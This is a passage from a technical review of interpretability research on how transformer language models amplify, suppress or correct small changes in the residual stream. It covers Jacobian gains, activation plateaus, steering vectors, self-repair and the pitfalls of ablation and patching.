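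| Model | Trained model ($c = 1$) | Non-normal part removed ($c = 0$) | Non-normal part doubled ($c = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.5 | 314 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 | 1.6 |

The untrained OLMo hardly responded to the same treatment. The size of the non-normal part alone can't explain the result, because the effective rank rose to 216 when random numbers of the same overall size replaced that part in Llama. In the trained models, the non-normal part also made the product of all the layers several orders of magnitude larger, as expected if it causes temporary growth.

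An effective rank of 45 is still far below 436, so the eigenvalues probably also contribute to the concentration. The test used each layer's average Jacobian over the 1,000 samples, and a product of averages can differ from the average of the products. The researchers also changed only the matrices and did not run a model without its non-normal part, so the test did not measure how removing that part would change the model's answers.

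### Neighbouring layers rarely line up

In the simplest account of amplification, each layer amplifies the signal along the same fixed direction. The largest gains can compound this way only if each layer's strongest output directions line up with the next layer's strongest input directions. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 strongest output directions of each layer with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. Their measure of overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random directions in a stream of 4,096 entries.

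The average was 0.016 in Llama and Gemma and 0.032 in the trained OLMo. Gemma's average was slightly below its random level of 0.025, which is higher than the other models' because its stream is narrower.

An overlap of 0.016 means that when a change leaves one layer along its strongest output directions, on average only 1.6% of its squared length lies along the next layer's strongest input directions. If the next layer enlarges that part fivefold and passes the rest on unchanged, the change becomes about 18% longer. It would become five times as long if it lay entirely along those input directions.

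Single layers don't usually write their strongest outputs along their own strongest inputs either. In Llama, the overlap was 0.04 in layer 2 and rose to about 0.70 in layer 29. Most of that rise came from the identity matrix; without it, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons in the early-middle layers write roughly along a direction they read. This can be true despite the low overlap, since the 64 directions compared are a small part of the stream and those neurons may use others.

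The evidence against a chain is weaker for some models than for others. Without the identity matrix, the overlap between neighbouring layers in OLMo's layers 6 to 14 was 0.09 to 0.15, six to nine times the random level. Aubry and colleagues (2025), whose work Fernando and Guitchounts discuss, found aligned directions across the layers of more than 30 models, and models with stronger alignment tended to have better benchmark scores. Comparing neighbouring layers also can't detect a chain that skips layers, because the residual stream can carry a change past the next layer to a later one that responds to it strongly.

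### A small change in a running model

The Jacobians in this study are exact, but for a simplified case. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's vector through each layer as if the text contained only one token. With only one token, an attention head always gives it a weight of 1, so no change to the vector can redirect the head's attention. The study therefore leaves out how earlier heads redirect the attention of later ones in GPT-2 small's name-choice circuit.

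*Chaos in reason* includes that route. Its main model is a 28-layer version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers split an attention head's response to a small change into two parts. With $X$ for the vectors at all positions, $A$ for the attention weights and $W$ for the matrix that maps what the head reads to what it writes,

$$\delta Y = (\delta A)\,X\,W + A\,(\delta X)\,W$$

The term with $\delta A$ represents redirected attention, and the term with $\delta X$ represents copying. The softmax's output changes by at most half as much as the scores, so any growth through redirection must come from the weights that set the scores or from what the head reads and writes. The heads' attention was neither fixed on one token nor spread evenly, so redirection remained possible. For the attention layers as a whole, the largest gain exceeded 1 at every depth and grew roughly with the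 square root of the text's length.

Normalisation works against this growth. For a stream vector $z$, its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\left(I - \frac{z\,z^\top}{\lVert z \rVert^2}\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of a small change that points along the stream, so lengthening the stream alone doesn't affect the components' inputs. The fraction divides what remains by the stream's current size.

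To see the combined effect, the researchers added tiny changes to one token's starting vector and measured their size after every layer. The changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, the size of a change was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial change multiplied the later one by 1.99. The researchers found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini.

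The size of the change stays level through the middle layers, which doesn't fit steady compounding there, at least for arbitrary changes. If a change grew by 8% per layer, it would reach 2.2 times its original size after ten layers. A change that stays level also becomes a smaller fraction of the residual stream as the stream grows.

However, a random change may grow little in overall length even when the network strongly amplifies one direction. This model's stream has 1,536 entries, so a random change has only about 2.6% of its length along any particular direction. If the network enlarged that part 40 times and left the rest alone, the change would become 43% longer, while a signal entirely along that direction would become 40 times as long. The effect on the logit difference could also grow even though the change shrinks in the late layers.

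### What an average over many prompts keeps

A Jacobian for one prompt mixes what a direction generally does with what it happens to do in that text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separates the two by averaging over 1,000 prompts. For each layer, the researchers computed

$$\bar J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial z^L_{t'}}{\partial z^l_t}\right]$$

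where $t$ is the token position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding gives one vector per vocabulary token, the direction in layer $l$ that raises that token's score most on average. These *lens vectors* are the basis of the readout that showed "halfway" and "done" while Sonnet 4.5 counted to five.

Averaging keeps effects that point the same way in most texts but loses those that depend on context. Suppose B writes five times A's signal on half of all prompts and does not respond to it on the rest. The slope is then 6 or 1, and the average of 3.5 is wrong for every prompt. Effects with opposite signs can cancel completely. In the name-choice task, the same position information favours "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, so its average effect on either name could be close to zero even though it determines the answer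 each time.

The researchers report that the individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, so a few extreme prompts can also dominate the average. Using medians instead of means gave fairly similar results. The average still identifies directions that the model uses. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, removing the lens vector for an intermediate step changed Sonnet 4.5's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from the logit lens or tuned lens.

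In the middle layers, a lens vector of length 1 made the next layer's MLP produce an output up to about ten times as long as a random vector of the same length did. This ratio was near 1 in the first third of the network and fell near the end. For the directions that single neurons write along, the ratio was near 1 in every layer.

The tenfold figure is the ratio of the MLP's output size for a lens vector to its output size for a random vector, so it doesn't show that the MLP enlarges either one. If a random vector of length 1 produced an output of length 0.05, a lens vector of the same length would produce 0.5, which is still shorter than the input. The output could also point in a completely different direction from the input. The researchers fed in each vector without the rest of the stream, so the MLP's gates may not have been in their usual state, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

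### Do task signals lie in the high-gain directions?

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the averaged Jacobian to sort directions by gain. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the singular values fell rapidly. They called the 1,536 directions with the largest singular values "live" and the other 768 "quiet", and removed the quiet part from the model's activations. On SAEBench, a benchmark that includes tests of how well a few features capture a concept, the reduced activations did better than the full ones. Results on a second benchmark were more mixed.

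This suggests that readable information is denser in the high-gain directions, but the filter is coarse, since two thirds of the stream counts as live. The researchers also chose the boundary themselves, after trying values from 768 to 1,792. Noroozi and colleagues warn that the quiet directions may still carry meaning and may matter in particular contexts, since their gain is low only on average.

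An intervention on Sonnet 4.5 gives more direct evidence that the direction of a signal can matter more than its size. The Anthropic researchers built vectors for many concepts and split each into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and replaced its choice with another item by changing one of the two parts.

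With both parts scaled to the same size, changing the lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for changing the remainder. The smaller effect disappeared when the researchers held the activations fixed along the relevant lens vectors, so later layers must have converted some of the remainder into those directions.

The result partly follows from the method, because a lens vector is defined as a direction that tends to make the model say a particular word. Some tasks depend on these directions much less than others. Removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across many layers, severely damaged multi-step reasoning but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected. The signals for those two tasks must therefore be able to reach the output without the strongest lens vectors.

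A high gain for arbitrary changes therefore doesn't show that a model amplifies the signal for a particular task. The signal may lie mostly in directions with ordinary gains, or the network may turn it into a larger change that has no effect on the logits. The two-dimensional replacement that reversed answers in the number-comparison task doesn't show amplification either, because a large change can have a strong effect without an unusually high gain.

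A direct test would start with the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre. Researchers could scale that difference down until the response is proportional to its size, then compare its effect on the logit difference with the effects of random changes of the same length. They would also need to compare its total effect with its direct effect, which doesn't pass through later layers. A signal that points along the answer direction would change the logit difference more than random changes do, even if no later layer responded to it.

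## Why do some small changes fade while others take hold?

A small change in the residual stream usually fades if it points in a random direction. It is more likely to take hold if it points along a direction the model uses for a concept, or if it moves the activation into a region where the model behaves differently. Concept directions have a modest advantage in the models measured so far. Most of the experiments measure how much later layers change overall, not whether the right answer becomes more likely.

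### Turning an activation towards a new direction

In a typical experiment, researchers run a model on a prompt and record the stream vector $a$ at the last token after an early layer. They choose a direction $d$ and turn the vector towards it by an angle $\alpha$, keeping its length the same:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a \rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp \rVert}$$

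Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. The researchers put the turned vector back into the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the result has moved. Repeating this for larger angles gives a curve of that change against the angle.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, changed GPT-2 small's activations after the first layer and measured the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after the change. When they turned a real activation in random directions, the divergence barely rose until about 40°. This flat region is called an *activation plateau*, and it did not appear when they started from a randomly drawn vector instead.

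A 40° turn moves the end of the vector by 68% of the vector's length, so it is not a small change. A write a tenth as long as the stream, as in an earlier example, turns the stream by less than 6°.

The curve also looks flatter when plotted as KL divergence than it would as change in the logits, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. A change one-tenth the size gives about a hundredth of the divergence. But this can't explain the whole plateau, because the random starting vectors showed no plateau on the same measure.

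### Where plateaus end

Plateaus have fairly sharp edges. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts' activations after the first layer of Qwen2 and OLMo models and moved in a straight line from one to the other. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it continues with "a". The model's output hardly changed near either end of the line and jumped in between. The difference between the logits for "quiet" and "a" followed a similar curve.

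Pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues think such pairs probably share a plateau. They divided each curve by its total change, so a straight line can still represent a small change.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. Untrained models gave almost straight lines. In Qwen2-0.5B's last layer, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign along a line with only one jump, so the jump does not come from a single neuron crossing its threshold.

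Plateaus also become flatter, and their edges sharper, when there are more layers between the change and the measurement. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) varied the layer where they changed GPT-2 Large's activations and the layer where they measured the effect. They found that the whole network contributes to the plateaus, early layers somewhat more than late ones.

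Freezing the attention outputs at their averages along the path made little difference, although a saturating softmax could in principle produce a plateau. Freezing the MLP outputs in the same way removed the plateaus completely. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, so plateaus don't require LayerNorm's rescaling.

### A plateau can still have a proportional response

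The response to a very small change can be proportional to its size even on a plateau. Suppose $x$ is how far an activation lies along the way from prompt A (0) to prompt B (1), and each layer changes it by the same rule:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.8x + 0.6x^2 - 0.4x^3$$

Near either prompt, each layer shrinks a tiny change by 20%. Halfway between them, each layer enlarges it by 10%.

| Starting position | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
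|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.012% |
| 2% | 0.23% | 0.025% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 26% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 74% | 91.5% |

A starting change of 2% still leaves roughly twice as large a final change as one of 1%, although both almost vanish. Activations at 40% and 60% lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so the gap between them grows from 20 to 83 percentage points. The same layers can therefore shrink one small difference and amplify another.

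Shinkle and Heimersheim found this pattern in the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, where the overall size of the Jacobians was low on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary.

Real changes don't necessarily shrink in absolute terms, however. In *Chaos in reason*, tiny changes stayed about the same size through the middle layers. A plateau would still appear if the distance between the two prompts' activations grew over those layers, because the change would then be a smaller share of that distance.

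### Why a model might suppress small changes

A model may need to suppress small changes if it stores more features than its stream has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If the model uses more, some must overlap, so an active feature slightly changes the readings of others.

The dot product of two random directions in such a stream typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. If 100 features of strength 1 are active, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by about 0.16. If each step of computation doubled this error, it would exceed 1 after three steps, and the readings would no longer distinguish absent features from present ones.

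In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a network can keep errors from building up across layers by alternating layers that compute with layers that correct errors. A correcting layer keeps the same features but reduces the interference between them by a large factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width $d$ can then compute with about $d^{1.5}$ features through many layers.

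The simplest way to correct interference is a threshold. Setting readings below 0.5 to 0 and readings above it to 1 removes interference of 0.16 and restores a feature that reads 0.9 to full strength, but it also erases a real signal of 0.3. The theory avoids this problem because its features are either fully present or fully absent, a simplification that Hänni and colleagues acknowledge.

Their networks also have no residual stream, so each layer's output replaces its input. In a transformer, interference stays in the stream unless a component writes something that cancels it.

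Plateaus fit this theory, but Hänni and colleagues call them only weak evidence for error correction. Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's co-authors, objected in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post that the post's results don't require superposition. He thinks they could follow from a model that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions.

A combination of plausible features does not always have a plateau around it. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. These activations did not have plateaus like those around real ones.

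### Testing whether concept directions are special

If plateaus come from error correction, a model should respond more readily to a change along one feature than to a mixture of several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by turning activations towards each direction in a pair and towards mixtures of the two. They usually made the change after an early layer and measured the distance it moved the residual stream at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the median distance over 30 short web-text prompts crossed a threshold.

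Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be these angles for the two pure directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture. The number $\varphi$ sets the mixture, with 0° giving only the first direction, 90° only the second and 45° an even mix. The researchers fitted an exponent $p$ to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

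When the two pure directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture crosses the threshold at

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

The table shows what this means if each pure direction crosses the threshold at 40°.

| Exponent $p$ | Angle for an even mixture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40° | The mixture works as well as a pure direction |
| 2.3 | 42° | Pure directions have a slight advantage |
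| 3 | 46° | Pure directions have a clearer advantage |
| Infinite | 65° | Each direction has its own independent threshold |

If the two directions cause later changes at right angles to each other, a proportional response gives $p = 2$, because the squared size of the combined change is the sum of the two squared sizes. An exponent above 2 therefore suggests a nonlinear response but does not prove one. A proportional response would also give an even mixture the angle expected for $p = 2.3$ if the two later changes partly opposed each other, with a cosine of about −0.09.

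The researchers compared six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. They built *contrastive* directions from matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They found *optimised* directions by searching automatically for ones with a large effect on later layers. The other four kinds came from a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis, random vectors, and average differences between unrelated activations.

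| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Optimised | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |

The last row is the strictest control, because its directions come from real activations but don't isolate a concept. It matters because Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 small was more sensitive to turns towards other real activations than to random turns. Heimersheim later became less confident in that result, because a better baseline might explain much of the difference.

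The exponent for contrastive directions was also above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. When the researchers gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions into random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

An exponent of 2.3 gives a pure direction only a small advantage over a mixture of two directions, but the advantage grows with the number of directions mixed. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 equally sensitive directions, the mixture would need a sine 1.35 times as large as a pure direction's to cross the threshold. If the pure direction crossed at 40°, the mixture would cross at about 60°.

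The true advantage may also be larger, since the contrastive directions probably don't match the model's own features exactly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a two-layer network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The network's true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the language-model result. But this network differs so much from a language model that the researchers put little weight on the exact values.

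A high exponent $p$ is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also say that plateaus might reflect general robustness learned in training rather than error correction.

### Searching for changes that take hold

The optimised directions come from a method by Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. They add a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ to the stream at an early layer and adjust its direction until it changes a later layer as much as possible. In a simple form, the search solves

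$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\;\sum_t \lVert z_t(\theta) - z_t(0)\rVert^2$$

where $z_t(\theta)$ is the later stream at token position $t$. The search does not use the right answer or a description of the behaviour to look for.

Some of the resulting vectors changed the model's behaviour in recognisable ways. Mack and Turner trained one for Qwen-1.8B-Base on a single arithmetic prompt, and it made the model reason step by step. The model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. Random vectors of the same length as these usually only rephrased the model's normal answer.

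The arithmetic result is one of the few that measure movement towards correct answers. But the model gained accuracy by writing out its reasoning over many tokens, so the result doesn't show that a weak signal for the right answer grew within one pass through the layers.

A vector can also be too short for the change to take hold, or so long that the model becomes incoherent. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, used the variety of the model's responses to choose a length. Variety peaked at $R = 0.7$ and fell sharply on both sides, and larger vectors produced nonsense.

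*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) compared optimised directions with the high-gain directions of the Jacobian, along which tiny changes are amplified most. Both had similar effects on logit differences, but the optimised directions had a modest advantage in generated text. A model's response to tiny changes can therefore help predict which larger changes will work.

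Many different directions can produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) reports hundreds of vectors at right angles to one another, each of which made a model write code.

### Moving from one basin to another

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, explain such steering as a move between plateaus, which they call basins. They traced circles through pairs of activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured where the following layers stretched or compressed each circle. The layers stretched the space between two real activations, forming a barrier, but usually did not stretch the space between two artificial ones. The barrier was higher for the real pair than for the artificial pair in at least 94% of comparisons.

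In Llama, artificial activations also came to resemble real ones as they passed through more layers, judging by how much each layer changed their length. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

To test how much basins matter, researchers steered Llama 3.1 from English towards Chinese. A change of fixed strength, tuned in advance, made 74.8% of the predicted tokens Chinese on a new kind of text. Choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin raised this to 77.9%. The best possible strength for each token would have given 82.4%. The basins therefore help predict how large a change needs to be, but a fixed strength works nearly as well.

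A change at one position can also persist through the rest of an answer. In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved only the first response token's activation into the basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations at most later tokens also fell into that basin.

### What happens to a weak signal from the model itself?

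A weak signal that rotates the residual stream by less than 6° would be well inside the plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel found for random rotations. It would have more effect if it pointed along a concept direction, but the measured exponents don't suggest that this alone would give a very weak signal a large effect.

A signal that the model produces itself differs from one that an experimenter adds, though, because plateaus surround real activations, including those that contain the model's own weak signal. The signal's effect depends on whether the activations for two prompts with different answers share a plateau. If they do, later layers may preserve the difference between them, or it may shrink relative to the rest of the stream. If a boundary separates them, later layers can push them apart even when they start close together.

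The evidence doesn't show whether small changes typically fade or take hold. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between activations from randomly chosen tokens, but they expect more complicated results for the same token in slightly different contexts, such as "in" after "The Colosseum is" and after "The Louvre is". Many of the other experiments changed the residual stream after the first or second layer, but a signal that first appears halfway through the network has fewer layers in which to fade or grow.

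The overall change in a model's output is also a poor measure of support for an answer, because a metric like KL divergence rises whether the right answer gains or loses probability. A more direct experiment would move a middle-layer activation in small steps from its value on the Colosseum prompt to its value on the Louvre prompt and plot the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". A jump partway would show that later layers separate the two answers at a boundary, while a straight line would suggest that they respond in proportion to the signal.

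## Why is the mechanism hard to isolate?

A component's effect depends on activity in the rest of the network, and every tool for measuring that effect either changes that activity or holds part of it fixed. Experimenters can therefore miss strong amplification, or measure amplification that occurs only under the experimental conditions.

### Credit for a product has no unique division

Suppose a model's output is A times B, with A = 2 and B = 3. Setting either factor to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so the two effects sum to 12. If both factors start at zero, restoring only one leaves the output at 0, so the two effects sum to 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each factor's effect over the possible orders of restoring them. It assigns 3 to each factor, which adds up to 6, but it would assign the same shares if A were a weak signal of 1 and B amplified it sixfold.

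Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate out the part of an effect that belongs to the combination. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output on the normal prompt and $Y_{00}$ the output on an altered one. In $Y_{10}$ only the component has its normal value, and in $Y_{01}$ only the rest of the network does. Then

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

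Restoring the component in the altered run changes the output by $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$. Removing it from the normal run changes the output by $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, which is larger than the first change by the interaction. If A and B each fall to 1 on the altered prompt, restoring A raises the output by 1 and removing A lowers it by 3, so the interaction is 2.

In a real circuit, restoring a component can have a very different effect size from removing it. On 1,000 prompts from GPT-2 small's name-choice task, restoring one Name Mover head in layer 9 added 2.58 logits, but removing it subtracted only 0.29. The heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored alone but a larger effect when removed.

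Groups of heads interact too. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the output 1.44 logits towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but 1.08 logits towards the wrong name when it is removed.

A zero interaction doesn't rule out amplification. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero when the later layers respond linearly. For example, if B writes five times A's signal and responds to nothing else, A's effect is 1.2 whether the experimenter removes or restores A, so the interaction is zero even though the gain is 6.

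*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that, in the same name-choice circuit, inputs that a later component requires together nearly always come from heads with different roles, while interchangeable inputs usually come from nearby layers.

### Later components make up for a removal

Self-repair is the best-known case of some parts of a model compensating for the loss of others. McGrath and colleagues studied it in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that had been suppressing the top answer suppressed it less. The pattern was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained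 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

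Part of this comes from the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it. If no later component responds, the right token's logit $\ell$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the old divisor. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The existing logit grows by 0.30 and the head's loss grows to 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The same calculation for a logit difference of 4 gives a fall of 0.43. Measuring a logit difference instead of a single logit therefore removes most of this kind of self-repair.

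Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for about 30% of its direct effect on average, but they warn that the figure is rough. They also found neurons in the last MLP that partly cancel a head's output in normal use and do less of this cancelling when the head is removed.

Such neurons can hide a large gain. Suppose a component F in the small network subtracts 0.8 whenever B writes its 1.0, and nothing otherwise. Removing A now lowers the output by 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.4 logits, so A's measured gain is 2. But B still responds to A as strongly as before, and the gain would be 6 if F were held fixed. If F subtracted 1.0, the measured gain would be 1, the same as under accumulation.

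*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backup heads compensate when other heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Mover heads lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the Name Movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

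Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads without knowing them in advance by measuring how much each head's effect grew after the Name Movers were removed. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that measuring one component at a time in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely silent backup from an irrelevant component. In a wider test on four groups of heads, the ranking agreed only weakly with the repair measured by freezing heads (average rank correlation of 0.12).

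### Is the compensation a reaction to the damage?

Component F is active even without damage. It subtracts 0.8 in every normal run, and removing A only stops the subtraction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair in general works this way.

One experiment had four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied just over half of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one. The experiment changed the signal of these core neurons in steps instead of removing it. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the opposite version of the statement, and 0 puts it halfway between the two.

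A backup that switched on only after damage would show a flat response followed by a rise. The responses were closer to straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is how much a later unit $r$ (a neuron or a direction in a component's weights) contributes to the verdict, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. The slope $\gamma_r$ was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 later units. It was negative for 52 of them, which means they oppose the core signal in normal use, and positive for the other 16, which contribute more when the signal is stronger. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted values at two held-out doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

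The 16 units with positive slopes behave as multiplication would predict, at least within the natural range of the signal. Their slopes compare logits with doses rather than with the core neurons' direct effects, so they are not gains. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 does not describe the network as a whole. On GPT-2 small's name-choice task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. The other three did not clearly follow it. Results from two tasks are limited evidence that self-repair has a single explanation.

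Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below the earlier 30%. But the two figures are shares of different quantities. They also measured a logit difference and swapped values between nearly identical prompts, and such swaps need not shrink the residual stream.

The dose scale helps explain why ablation studies disagree. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, would remove the difference between the two statements. Setting it to zero instead gives a dose of −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. The same ablation would give a different dose for another pair of statements.

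### Small contributions disappear in the noise

Suppose 100 components each add 0.01 logits to a signal's effect, for a total of 1.0. If a component's measured effect varies by 0.5 logits from prompt to prompt, a test on 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.035, more than three times the size of each contribution. Detecting one component at two standard errors would take 10,000 prompts. Removing all 100 together would produce an effect that is easy to detect, but the researcher would first have to know which ones to remove.

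Real models do spread their work across many neurons that each contribute a little. Rushing and Nanda estimated that removing an attention head changed the direct effects of about 40% of the neurons in the last layer by small amounts that mostly cancelled out. The neurons that compensated most for the missing head also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

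An attention operation may also be spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could move information through a combination of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A similar comparison between two layers suggested that some features span layers too. Removing one head may therefore remove only part of an operation, and the remaining heads may still perform enough of it to produce the answer.

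### Patching can create activations that the model never produces

Two natural activations can combine into an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They also find that, in language models, three common kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural distribution.

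The departure is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal use, especially when that pathway produces the answer the researcher predicted. Suppose a neuron responds only when A's output exceeds 0.3, which never happens on natural text. Doubling A's output from 0.2 to 0.4 would activate the neuron, and the extra logits would look like multiplication. Grant and colleagues demonstrate such cases only in constructed examples, so their work doesn't show how often they occur in language models.

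A distance check can flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, records the mean and covariance of a component's normal activations and computes

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a - \mu)}$$

for each patched activation $a$. It flags values above 2 by default. For a bell-shaped distribution in 768 dimensions, however, an ordinary activation has a distance of about 28. The threshold should therefore come from the distances of unaltered activations, not from a fixed number. Even then, the check can't show whether later layers respond to the unnatural part.

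### Circuit tracing holds two possible multipliers still

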